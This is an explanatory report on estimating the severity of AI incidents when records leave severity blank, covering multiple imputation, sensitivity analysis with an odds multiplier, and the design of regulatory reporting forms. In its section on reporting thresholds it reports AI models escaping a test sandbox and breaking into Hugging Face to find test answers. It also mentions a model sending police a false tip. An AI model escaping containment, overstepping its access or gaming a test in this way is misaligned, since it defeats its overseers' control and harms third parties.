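Weights become unreliable when a source rarely records severity. If only 7 of the 700 news reports had a rating, each would count as 100 reports, and one wrong rating would shift the severe share by 10 percentage points.

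### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills in the blanks several times instead of weighting the recorded reports. For the example table it takes five steps:

1. Estimate the severe share among recorded reports from each source, which is 20% for official reports and 10% for news reports.
2. Draw a slightly different pair of plausible shares, such as 22% and 9%, because the first pair comes from a limited number of reports.
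3. Label each blank report "severe" or "not severe" at random, using the drawn share for its source.
4. Calculate the severe share of all 1,000 reports, and its variance, as if the table had always been complete.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and combine the results.

Five rounds might produce these copies of the table:

| Copy | Severe among the 400 blanks | Severe share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 13.4% |
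| 2 | 35 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 57 | 14.2% |
| 4 | 39 | 12.4% |
| 5 | 45 | 13.0% |

The combined estimate is the average, 13.0%. Rubin's formula gives its variance:

T = U + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of copies, U is the average of the variances within each copy, and B is the variance of the estimates between copies. U reflects uncertainty from sampling incidents, and B reflects uncertainty about the blanks. In squared percentage points, U is 1.13 and B is 0.74, so T is 1.13 + 1.2 × 0.74 = 2.02. The standard error is the square root of T, or 1.42 points.

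The 95% margin is then about 3.0 points either way, including a small allowance for having only five copies. With many copies, it would be about 2.7 points. An analyst who filled in the table once and treated the filled-in values as real data would report a margin of only 2.1 points.

When source is the only other field, weighting and multiple imputation give the same estimate. Multiple imputation is more useful when an analyst predicts severity from many fields.

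### Which fields belong in the imputation model

*Principled missing data methods for researchers* recommends including three kinds of field:

- Fields that the analyst wants to study. In a comparison of vehicles and chatbots, the model must include the type of system. Otherwise it fills in both types from the same pool, which makes them look more alike than they are.
- Fields related to whether the value is blank, such as the source and the age of the record. These make the missing-at-random assumption more plausible.
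- Fields related to the missing value itself, such as whether the system controlled a physical machine. These make the filled-in values more accurate.

One field closely related to the missing value can affect an estimate more than many weakly related ones. Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, studied 33,798 adults in Zambia, of whom 32% had no HIV test result. Everyone had answered a question about their own status. When the researchers filled in the missing results without using that answer, the completed data implied that only 69% to 74% of the people who said they were HIV-positive had the virus, compared with 97% of those in that group who took the test. Adding more than a dozen other fields, such as household wealth and smoking, barely changed the estimate of overall HIV prevalence from about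 17.5%, but adding self-reported status raised it to 18.1%.

A field that helps predict a missing value may also have blanks. If two such fields predict the value equally well, *Analyses using multiple imputation need to consider missing data in auxiliary variables* advises choosing the more complete one.

### Blood alcohol in fatal crashes

For more than 20 years, NHTSA has used multiple imputation to fill in drivers' missing blood alcohol levels in a national database of fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* (2026), test results were available for 36% of the 55,620 drivers involved in fatal crashes in 2024. The rate was 58% for drivers who died but only 18% for those who survived. Results are missing mainly because police do not test every driver.

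*Multiple Imputation of Missing Blood Alcohol Concentration (BAC) Values in FARS* (Subramanian and Utter, 2003) describes a two-stage model that predicts first whether a driver had any alcohol in their blood, and then how much. NHTSA fits the model separately for each class of vehicle, because motorcyclists are far more likely to have been drinking than truck drivers. Other predictors include the time of day, the driver's age, seat-belt use and previous convictions. Apart from vehicle class, the strongest predictor is the police officer's opinion on whether alcohol was involved. The software draws ten values for each missing BAC value.

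The effect is large. These figures combine Subramanian and Utter's results for tested drivers with the estimates for all drivers in Subramanian (2002), in *Transitioning to Multiple Imputation*:

| Share of drivers with any alcohol in their blood | 1982 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with a known test result | 64% | 44% |
| All drivers, after imputation | 41% | 26% |

Complete-case analysis would have overstated drinking by 23 points in 1982 and 18 points in 1995, if the imputed figures are right. Subramanian and Utter found strong evidence that drivers with no result were more often sober than those with one.

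Subramanian and Utter checked the model by hiding a quarter of the known results and imputing them. The model gave 63% for 1982, when the true figure was 64%, and matched the true figure of 44% for 1995. But they hid results at random, and real blanks are not random. The check shows that the model reproduces the patterns among tested drivers, but it can't show that untested drivers follow the same patterns. Subramanian and Utter themselves doubted the value of a formal test of this kind.

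The police opinion was also often blank, for reasons that varied between states. Sometimes the officer had seen no sign of alcohol, and sometimes a local policy was the reason. Subramanian and Utter treated "missing" as a third answer alongside "yes" and "no", though they called this approach not fully satisfactory. An analyst of AI incidents could treat a blank deployer field the same way.

The standard errors also don't cover the choice of model or the missing-at-random assumption, because Rubin's formula measures uncertainty within a single model. For the share of fatal crashes that involved alcohol, the standard errors were between 0.3 and 0.5 points in every year from 1982 to 2000. Yet when NHTSA replaced its older statistical model with this one, the estimate for 1982 rose from 57% to 59%, a change several times larger than the standard error.

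Where tests are scarce, the estimates depend heavily on the model. In 2024 only 8% of Mississippi's drivers had a known test result, compared with 86% of Montana's. NHTSA fits the model to national data, so Mississippi's estimate relies mostly on patterns from other states. The agency advises great caution when comparing states.

AI incident databases have no field as useful as the police officer's opinion. The closest equivalent would be a provisional judgement of severity by whoever files the report.

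### Making the blank reports more severe

A pattern-mixture model treats the reports as a mixture of two groups, those with a recorded severity and those without, and lets the analyst specify how the groups differ. For a yes/no field, the analyst needs only one number, the odds multiplier k, which is the odds of severe harm in blank reports divided by the odds in recorded reports from the same kind of source. When k is 1, severity is missing at random.

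Here is the full calculation for k = 3:

| | Official sources | News only |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of severe harm in recorded reports | 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 | 35 ÷ 315 = 0.111 |
| Odds in blank reports (three times as high) | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| Severe share of blank reports (odds ÷ (1 + odds)) | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| Severe incidents among blank reports | 21.4 of 50 | 87.5 of 350 |
| Severe incidents in total | 71.4 | 122.5 |

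The total is 193.9 severe incidents, or 19.4%. Other values of k give these results:

| k | Severe among official blanks | Severe among news blanks | Severe share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 18.4 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 63.6 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 21.4 | 87.5 | 19.4% |
| 5 | 27.8 | 125.0 | 23.8% |

The tipping point for the regulator's decision is a k of about 3.2, where the severe share passes 20%. It falls to about 2 if the 1,000 reports are a random sample and the regulator wants the whole 95% interval to stay below 20%.

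Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, call k the "informative missingness odds ratio". Setting k to zero makes none of the blank reports severe, and letting it grow without limit makes all of them severe, so these extremes are the worst-case bounds. Because k multiplies odds and not percentages, it cannot push a share above 100%, and k = 2 does not quite double the severe share among blanks. For news reports, that share rises from 10% to 18%.

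In multiple imputation, the analyst adds the natural logarithm of k (1.10 for k = 3) to the log odds of severe harm before filling in the blanks. Everything else stays the same, including Rubin's formula. Leacy and colleagues did this with the HIV survey:

| Assumption about people with no test result | Estimated HIV prevalence |
|---|---|
| Drop them (complete-case analysis) | 17.1% |
| Missing at random (k = 1) | 18.1% |
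| k = 5 for people who said they were negative or would not say, k = 1 for the rest | 21.3% |
| k = 5 for everyone | 24.9% |
| Worst-case bounds | 11.7% to 43.5% |

Even setting k = 5 for everyone gives a much narrower range than the worst-case bounds. The third row is more realistic than the fourth, because people who say they are HIV-positive have less reason to avoid the test than people who are hiding it.

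### Is the tipping point plausible?

The data cannot reveal k, so someone with knowledge of the incidents has to judge whether a value of 3.2 is believable. It helps that k has a second meaning. Within each source, it is also the odds ratio for a blank in severe incidents compared with other incidents. Spineli, Kalyvas and Pateras (2019), in *Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions*, define it both ways. For news reports with k = 3, the numbers are:

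| News reports | Severe | Not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severity recorded | 35 | 315 |
| Severity blank | 87.5 | 262.5 |

The odds of severe harm are three times as high in blank reports (1 to 3) as in recorded ones (1 to 9). The odds of a blank are also three times as high for severe incidents (87.5 ÷ 35 = 2.5) as for the others (262.5 ÷ 315 ≈ 0.83).

An expert who cannot say how severe the unknown incidents were may still know how reporters behave. At the tipping point, news reports would have to leave severity blank for 73% of severe incidents but only 45% of the others. That is hard to believe if journalists seldom leave out a death or serious injury. For official reports, the figures would be 31% and 12%, which is more believable if serious cases stay under investigation longer.

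The analyst should therefore use a separate k for each source:

| | News k = 0.5 | News k = 1 | News k = 2 | News k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official k = 1 | 11.3% | 13.0% | 15.9% | 18.3% |
| Official k = 3 | 12.5% | 14.1% | 17.0% | 19.4% |
| Official k = 10 | 13.9% | 15.6% | 18.4% | 20.8% |

The result depends mostly on the news reports, because they account for 350 of the 400 blanks. If k for news reports is at most 2, the severe share stays below 20% even if every blank official report was severe. The regulator can therefore focus on finding out how journalists report harm.

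Knowing why fields are blank can narrow the possibilities further. Higgins and colleagues recommend using the reasons to choose k, so that patients who left a trial because they were getting worse get a different k from patients who moved away. In the previous section's example of annotators who ran out of time, the 210 news reports they never reached should resemble the ones they reviewed, so only the other 140 blank news reports and the 50 blank official reports need a k. Setting k to 3 for those reports gives a severe share of 17.1% instead of 19.4%, and the tipping point rises from about 3.2 to about 5.

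A group of blank fields is hardest to judge when the fields are blank for several reasons. In the HIV survey, people who had never taken a test included some who had no access to one, some who thought they were at low risk and some who feared a positive result. Leacy and colleagues suggest trying values from 0.5 to 2 for a group like this.

### Selection models

In a selection model, the analyst specifies how the chance that severity is recorded depends on severity itself, rather than how severe the blank reports are. If the analyst sets those recording rates by hand, the two approaches are interchangeable. For example, assuming that severity is recorded for 29% of severe news incidents and 55% of the others is the same as assuming k = 3.

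The economist James Heckman's 1976 model uses the data to estimate how a value, such as a financial loss, is related to whether it is recorded. One equation is for the value and another is for whether it is recorded. The model assumes that the unexplained variation in both follows a bell curve. In 1994 the statisticians Peter Diggle and Michael Kenward proposed a similar model for studies that measure people repeatedly. In their model, the chance that someone drops out may depend on the measurement that the researchers never obtained.

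The extra information these models add to the recorded data comes from the assumed shape of the complete data. The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* illustrates this with an invented example in which blood pressure readings are divided into 11 categories. Among recorded readings, 1.5% are in the lowest category and 2.3% in the highest. An analyst who assumes that the complete data are symmetrical will infer that low readings are more often missing than high ones. But the same recorded readings could also occur if blood pressure in this population is slightly lopsided and readings are missing completely at random.

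Assuming a particular shape for the distribution is especially risky with AI incident data, because financial losses are rarely symmetrical and a few huge losses can dominate the total. A yes/no field such as "severe" has no such shape, so a selection model has to rely on assumptions about how the other fields relate to severity and to whether severity was recorded. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* warns that results from selection models can be very sensitive to errors in untestable assumptions.

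It is safer to choose the strength of the relationship than to estimate it. *How much can we learn about missing data?*, a study of a psychiatric trial, uses a selection model but fixes that strength at a range of values based on expert opinion. Used this way, a selection model is a sensitivity analysis much like varying k.

### Ordered severity levels

The method also works for a scale with several levels. One option is to multiply by k the odds that a blank report is at or above each level. Suppose the 350 news reports with a recorded severity divide among five levels as shown below, with the top two levels making up the 35 severe ones. For k = 3:

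| Level | Recorded reports | Recorded reports at or above this level | Blank reports at or above this level | Blank reports at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 140 | 100% | 100% | 64 |
| Minor | 105 | 60% | 82% | 89 |
| Moderate | 70 | 30% | 56% | 109 |
| Severe | 28 | 10% | 25% | 67 |
| Critical | 7 | 2% | 6% | 20 |

(The last column adds up to 349 because of rounding.)

The top two levels together contain 87.5 blank reports before rounding, the same as in the yes/no calculation. The analyst does not have to assign numbers to the levels, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse "critical" is than "severe".

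Using the same k at every severity level is an assumption. Deaths are hard to conceal, but a company may be able to hide an injury, so k could be above 1 for "moderate or worse" and below 1 for "critical". The analyst can use different values as long as the share of incidents at or above each level never rises as severity increases.

An analyst can also specify a recording rate for each level. In the blood pressure example, the rate rises from 65% in the lowest category to 100% in the highest. The missing readings then average 138.6, 13 points below the recorded ones. The average of the recorded readings is only 1.6 points too high because 12% of the readings are missing.

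### Several blank fields at once

When severity, cause and model version all have blanks, analysts usually impute the missing values with chained equations. The software first puts a rough guess in every blank. It then predicts each field in turn from the other two, and repeats the cycle until the results stabilize.

Combining this method with k is difficult, and Leacy and colleagues warned in 2017 that the combination had no strong theoretical foundation. Tompsett, Leacy and colleagues set out the models formally in *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* (2018), and recommend that the prediction for each field also take account of which other fields are blank. This makes sense for AI incidents, because a report too vague to name the model may also be vague about the harm.

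The remaining difficulty is that the meaning of k changes whenever the analyst adds a field. k then compares blank and recorded reports that have the same source, cause, version and pattern of other blanks, and no expert has experience of such narrow groups. Tompsett and colleagues describe an earlier study of blood pressure in very old people, in which the researchers entered one difference between missing and recorded readings but the imputed data showed a much larger one.

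The same problem arises in the example table, which has only one extra field. Most of the blanks are in news reports, which are usually milder, so with k = 1 within each source, the odds of severe harm are only 0.77 times as high in blank reports overall as in recorded ones. If an expert says that blank reports are "about as severe as the recorded ones", an analyst might enter this as k = 1, but k within each source has to be about 1.3 to match that description. This gives a severe share of 14.2%, the same as complete-case analysis.

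Tompsett and colleagues therefore suggest asking experts about the simple overall difference and then calculating the k that would produce it. For the example table, an analyst could ask, "Of 100 news reports that give the severity, 10 are severe. How many would be severe in 100 news reports that leave it out?" Because the question covers only one source, an answer of 25 means that k is 3.

### Guidance from clinical trials

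Patients often drop out of clinical trials, so medical researchers have had to agree on how to report analyses of missing data. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends that researchers always examine their assumptions about why data are missing and include sensitivity analysis in the primary reporting of a trial's findings. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be publishing the table of k values next to the headline figure instead of in an appendix.

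*Nonignorable missing data* supports this recommendation but warns against doing a sensitivity analysis for its own sake. Analysts should first build the best imputation model they can from the recorded fields, then test only scenarios that specialists find plausible. If nobody has a firm idea of what is plausible, the textbook recommends a careful imputation model over a poorly constructed sensitivity analysis. But for AI incidents, following this advice would leave readers with 13.0% and no indication of how far the figure could move. Reporting a tipping point avoids most of the problem, because the analyst doesn't have to choose a value of k in advance and readers can judge the result for themselves.

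*A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found nine trials that had shifted the imputed values in this way, and only two gave any reason for the size of the shift.

Simple methods are also easier to explain. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* uses a pattern-mixture model because regulators and trial statisticians found its assumptions easier to understand than those of a selection model.

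According to *Nonignorable missing data*, regulators prefer analysts to vary the shift separately for each treatment group. The example table shows why this matters for comparisons. Among recorded reports, official ones are severe twice as often as news ones. If k is the same for both sources, the two rates become equal only when k reaches about 7.3, so the difference looks very robust. If k stays at 1 for official reports and varies only for news reports, the rates become equal at about 3.9.

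The conclusion an analyst tests should also matter. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* advises judging a tipping point against the smallest difference important to patients. The regulator's decision changes at 20%, so that is the threshold that matters here. The claim that the severe share is above 10% may also have a tipping point, but that tipping point is irrelevant to the audit programme.

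Some conclusions hold under nearly every assumption about the missing data. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Patients with a known outcome were 1.57 times as likely to improve on the drug as on a placebo. This ratio was 1.42 when k was 2 in both groups and 1.70 when k was one half. The evidence of a benefit disappeared only in the worst case for the drug, in which every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every missing patient on placebo improved.

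### Applying the method to AI incidents

No published study appears to have used multiple imputation to fill in severity in AI incident records, or to have tested a conclusion about severity against different values of k. In the closest work, Abraham and colleagues weighted self-driving incidents by severity, using the available ratings of overall national-security impact, unadjusted, as a stand-in for severity. They found that 96% of the incidents were "negligible" or "minor" and only three were "substantial", each with a weight of 10. If sparse reporting had hidden the severity of one more substantial incident, there would be four, a third more than they counted. They call for validated severity scales and suggest checking the results against NHTSA's crash data.

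Giudici and colleagues take a rating of 0 in the AI Incident Tracker's data to mean that no positive severity was recorded. For any incident whose harm went unreported, this amounts to assuming that k is zero.

A basic analysis needs only three counts: severe, not severe and blank. For the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first release, these are 11, 87 and 294. The release has no separate sources to adjust for, so a single k gives:

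| k | Severe share of the 392 crashes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 11.2% |
| 2 | 17.9% |

Manufacturers are more likely to learn about serious injuries than minor ones, so k is probably below 1 and the complete-case figure of 11.2% is probably too high. The claim that at least 5% of the crashes were severe has a tipping point of about 0.24, so it would be wrong only if the odds of severe harm were more than four times as high in crashes with injury information as in those without it. A difference that large is possible for companies that rely on customers to report crashes, so even this claim is uncertain until someone investigates a sample of the crashes with missing injury information.

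## How can forms and follow-up reduce misleading blanks?

A good reporting form prevents some blanks and records the reason for the rest. Investigators can then examine a random sample of the reports that still have blanks to estimate how many of those incidents were severe. Neither step helps with incidents that the reporting rules exclude.

### What the forms cover

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page has drafts of a form and guidance for these reports. It lists August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for one of these requirements, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

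A separate form covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models that other products are built on. The European Commission released the form in November 2025, and its fields follow Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for these models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

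The OECD has published 29 criteria for incident reports, and CSET researchers proposed a set of components in 2025. Sidhu and colleagues compared both with the Commission's approach and wrote their own template. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, lists only four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

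| Form or proposal | Severity | Cause | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (draft) | Type of harm, number of users affected | Free text, then root cause in the final report | Software and firmware versions |
| EU, general-purpose models | The harm and who suffered it | Chain of events and root cause | Model involved |
| OECD criteria | Types and extent of harm, groups affected | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance and misuse | Focus on how people used the system |
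| CSET components | Type and severity of harm, whether anyone can remedy it | Detailed categories | Model and system documentation |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Types of harm, numbers affected, economic damage | Checklist and free text | Model name and version |
| California | Reasons the incident qualifies | Short description | No item |

Even a completed form may not show how severe an incident was. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has one box for death and another for harm to a person's health, but no severity scale. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), harm to health includes both temporary impairments and life-threatening injuries. An analyst could count the deaths on these forms but not rank the injuries without reading every description.

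The template by Sidhu and colleagues puts an asterisk, the usual sign for a compulsory field, next to fields such as the types of harm, the suspected causes and the model version. The number of people affected and the economic damage have no asterisk, so reporters can skip the fields most useful for judging severity. Sidhu and colleagues leave these fields optional because the figures can be hard to establish when someone files the first report.

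The version fields on the Commission's high-risk form include a serial number and a batch number, like those for a physical product. They suit a medical scanner better than a chatbot because the form has no separate field for system instructions or safeguards.

### How a threshold removes whole records

In summer 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. The local news site Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack.

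California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

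Amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. At an August hearing, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The public knows about the breach because the two companies disclosed it.

The same event was reportable in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI told European regulators about it. A database built from California's reports would therefore lack an incident that a European one could include. The absence of reports from other developers is equally hard to interpret. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes from test environments, but other companies may have had them too. By September, Meta had also disclosed unauthorised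 actions by its agents.

A reporting threshold can make incident data look better than they are. If a law required reports only of incidents known to be severe, the 1,000 incidents in the example table would produce 85 records, all of them severe and none with a blank severity field. An audit of completeness would find nothing wrong, even though the data would omit the 400 incidents of unknown severity, some of them probably severe.

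The EU's draft guidance avoids part of this problem by keeping uncertain cases in the data until someone can classify them. A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is irreversible, but a provider that does not yet know whether it is irreversible should still file an initial report.

Thresholds can also depend on cause. Under the draft guidance, an incident is reportable only if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, and harm due to users' unexpected errors is excluded. A company that does not know the cause might decide it has nothing to report. The incidents it does report would all appear to involve an AI failure, because that was the condition for reporting them.

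#### New York and the White House

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so it has the same gap. The Paypers, a news site, reported in November 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the act gives some companies an incentive not to report and that no standards exist for what a report should contain.

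Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the White House's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official in charge of designing the process for filing reports. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" to include significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The agencies also encourage reports of near misses.

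This definition is much broader than California's, but it also depends partly on cause. It excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker, for example through hidden instructions on a web page. Until investigators know whether an attacker was involved, they cannot be sure which kind of incident they have.

#### Counting what falls below the threshold

According to the Commission's guidance, thresholds protect authorities from a flow of reports that require no action. As a compromise, a reporting scheme could require a full report for each serious incident and a monthly count of the others, by model version and approximate severity. Authorities would have little extra to read, and analysts could calculate what share of incidents were serious. No AI reporting scheme appears to have tested this.

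GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Even regulators with broader reporting rules lack a reliable count. Uuk reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

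California's requirements may also change. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies in September to develop safety regulations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps in November. Analysts comparing data from different years will need to know when any new threshold took effect, as with NHTSA's 2025 rule change.

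### Recording why a field is blank

Drug regulators already distinguish between several kinds of blank. ICH E2B(R3), the international standard for electronic reports of drug reactions, has codes that a sender can enter in place of a missing value. The examples in the last column apply these codes to AI.

| Code | Meaning | Example in an AI incident record |
|---|---|---|
| NASK | Nobody asked | No annotator has looked at the report |
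| ASKU | Someone asked, but could not find out | The user did not know which model answered |
| MSK | The sender has the value but withholds it | A company keeps the version confidential |
| UNK | A value exists, but the sender does not know it | The harm was real, but its extent is unclear |
| NA | No value applies | A fraudster's deepfake tool worked as designed |
| NI | No information, even about why the value is missing | An empty cell |

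The standard has no code for "not yet known". An AI form could add one, along with the date the reporter expects an answer.

The codes still leave some ambiguity. For each sign of a serious reaction, such as a hospital stay, the standard accepts "true" or "no information", but not "false". A patient who was not hospitalized therefore gets the same entry as one whose hospitalization status is unknown. An AI incident form needs to distinguish "no harm" from "harm not reported", as do a language model's ratings.

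Reason codes are useful because analysts can treat each kind of blank differently. Suppose the 400 blank reports in the example table had these codes:

| Reason for the blank | Reports | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet reviewed | 210 news | Treat them like the reviewed news reports, if annotators worked in random order |
| Reviewed, but severity unknown | 140 news | Investigate a random sample |
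| Not yet known | 30 official | Wait for the investigations to end |
| Withheld | 20 official | Ask the regulator for the total number of severe cases |

Without the codes, the worst-case range for the severe share is 40 percentage points wide. If the regulator supplies the total for the withheld reports and the open investigations finish, all 300 official reports have a known severity. Apart from chance differences between the reviewed and unreviewed reports, the only remaining uncertainty is then in 140 of the 490 reviewed news reports, or two-sevenths. News reports are 70% of the total, so the codes reduce the range to 0.7 × 2/7, or 20 points, without anyone finding out the severity of any more news reports.

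### Reports in stages

Some fields are blank because the report is due before anyone knows the answer. The EU's draft guidance allows 2 days for a report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. It tells providers to submit an incomplete initial report if necessary to meet the deadline. On the draft form, providers mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and give the expected date of the next one. An analyst can then tell whether a missing cause is still under investigation or could not be established.

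The shorter deadlines for deaths create a new bias in first reports. A company has less time to investigate a death than a serious injury, so its first report on the death may contain less detail. Analysts should therefore compare only final reports.

Other EU forms specify which fields are compulsory at each stage. The European Commission's template for financial firms has an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report, and the Commission's instructions for such reports state when each field becomes mandatory. Firms can fill in later fields early if they already have the information.

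Under the EU's rules for the security of digital products, companies file an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. According to guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), some answers carry over by default from one stage to the next unless the company changes them. This saves work for a product's name but is risky for severity. If someone enters "minor" on the first day and nobody checks it again, that first impression appears in the final report as a settled fact. A safer form would copy the old rating but require the reporter to confirm it before submitting the final report.

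A staged record also needs several dates. In one case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A single "incident date" could mean any of these. The Commission's form has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it, when the company realised it was reportable, and when the company submitted the report. Databases should also keep the old value whenever an update replaces it, so analysts don't have to compare saved copies.

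Later reporting stages help only if the evidence still exists. Under the draft guidance, providers must tell the authorities before altering an AI system in ways that could affect the investigation of causes. Such alterations can include software updates and changes to log files. GovAI recommends that rules specify which data developers must preserve. These measures are meant to prevent permanent blanks about the cause of an incident and the version of the system involved, but no study appears to have measured how many they prevent.

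### Estimates, ranges and defaults

Reporters may leave a field blank because they know only roughly what belongs there. The template by Sidhu and colleagues lets them mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". GMF has similar labels for causes, "known" and "potential". An analyst can run a calculation with and without the estimates to see whether the conclusion changes.

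Forms can make approximate answers easier to give by offering ranges. In the earlier example of 101 incidents, 40 had an unknown financial loss, so nobody could put an upper limit on the average. If all 40 reporters had ticked "under $100,000", the average would lie between about $30,000 and $70,000. Reporters who tick the highest range should also have to give an estimate, because "over $100 million" has no upper limit.

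A severity field should start empty. If a form opens with "negligible" already selected, a reporter who skips the question is recorded as having judged the harm negligible. Reporters should have to select "no harm" themselves and note how they checked. This design takes little work, and database operators could easily measure its effect by showing reporters one of the two versions at random and comparing how often each produces "negligible".

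### Automatic versions and confidential fields

Software can record an AI system's version more reliably than a user can. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers log version identifiers and settings while a system runs. A "report a problem" button in a chatbot could then attach them to the user's report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also recommend exploring ways to collect technical information automatically.

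Automated reporting would also leave gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Matias and Zhang say that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot observe incidents, so reporting has to include the companies that deploy the models. As with vehicle telemetry, developers with good automatic records could appear to have more incidents than those without them. A record should therefore show whether the version came from a log, the user or a journalist.

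People can give regulators some information in confidence instead of leaving it blank. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies.

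According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the public should get some of this information as anonymised totals in an annual report, starting in January 2027. Totals by severity and model version would help outside analysts most, but the law does not list either among the contents of an incident report, so officials would have to extract them from the descriptions or ask the companies.

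Confidentiality addresses only part of a company's reluctance, because a candid report can still help a regulator or prosecutor build a case. On the EU form for general-purpose models, the Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. GovAI goes further and recommends trials of "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. In US aviation, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports to a NASA-run system since 1976, and its analysts may call them back for details. The system has lasted long enough to show that the arrangement is workable, but that doesn't tell us how many blanks it prevents.

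### Do compulsory fields produce invented answers?

Compulsory fields can lead people to invent answers, especially if the form does not accept "unknown". The template by Sidhu and colleagues has an asterisk beside the model version but no box for "unknown". A user who knows only that the product was ChatGPT might type "unknown", guess a version or give up on the report.

Health data show that compulsory questions get answered. The seriousness field was compulsory in the South Korean drug reports described earlier and was never blank, but it was blank in 44% of the South African reports. The comparison does not show whether the extra answers were correct. The countries also differ in many ways, so the form may not explain the whole gap.

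A guess can be more misleading than a blank. Suppose the form behind the example table had made severity compulsory, and all 400 reporters who did not know the answer had chosen "not severe". The share of incidents recorded as severe would be 8.5%, and the worst-case range would shrink from 40 percentage points to zero. An analyst would have no reason to look further, even though the forced answers added no information about severity.

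The best solution is to require reporters to enter either a severity level or a reason for not giving one. Some would choose "unknown" because it is quick, so the form could require a short explanation from companies, which have the staff and records to provide one. Regulators could also compare how often each company chooses "unknown".

Compulsory questions have another drawback, because volunteers may not finish a long form. The whole record would then be missing, which is harder to correct than a blank field. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file, and Sidhu and colleagues would limit the first report to information the reporter can reasonably provide. A short public form and a longer one for companies would meet both aims. Dixon and Frase also warn against relying on voluntary reports alone. They found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare led to missing incidents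 and data that analysts could not compare.

### Investigating a random sample of the blanks

Some fields will stay blank however good the form is. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau addressed a similar problem in postal surveys in 1946. The surveys were cheap, but many people did not reply. Interviewers could get answers from most of these people, but at a much higher cost. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed interviewing a random sample of them and using the sample's answers to represent the rest.

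For the example table, the method has four steps:

1. List the 400 blank reports and choose 80 at random.
2. Investigate the 80, for example by contacting the people involved, checking court records and asking the developer.
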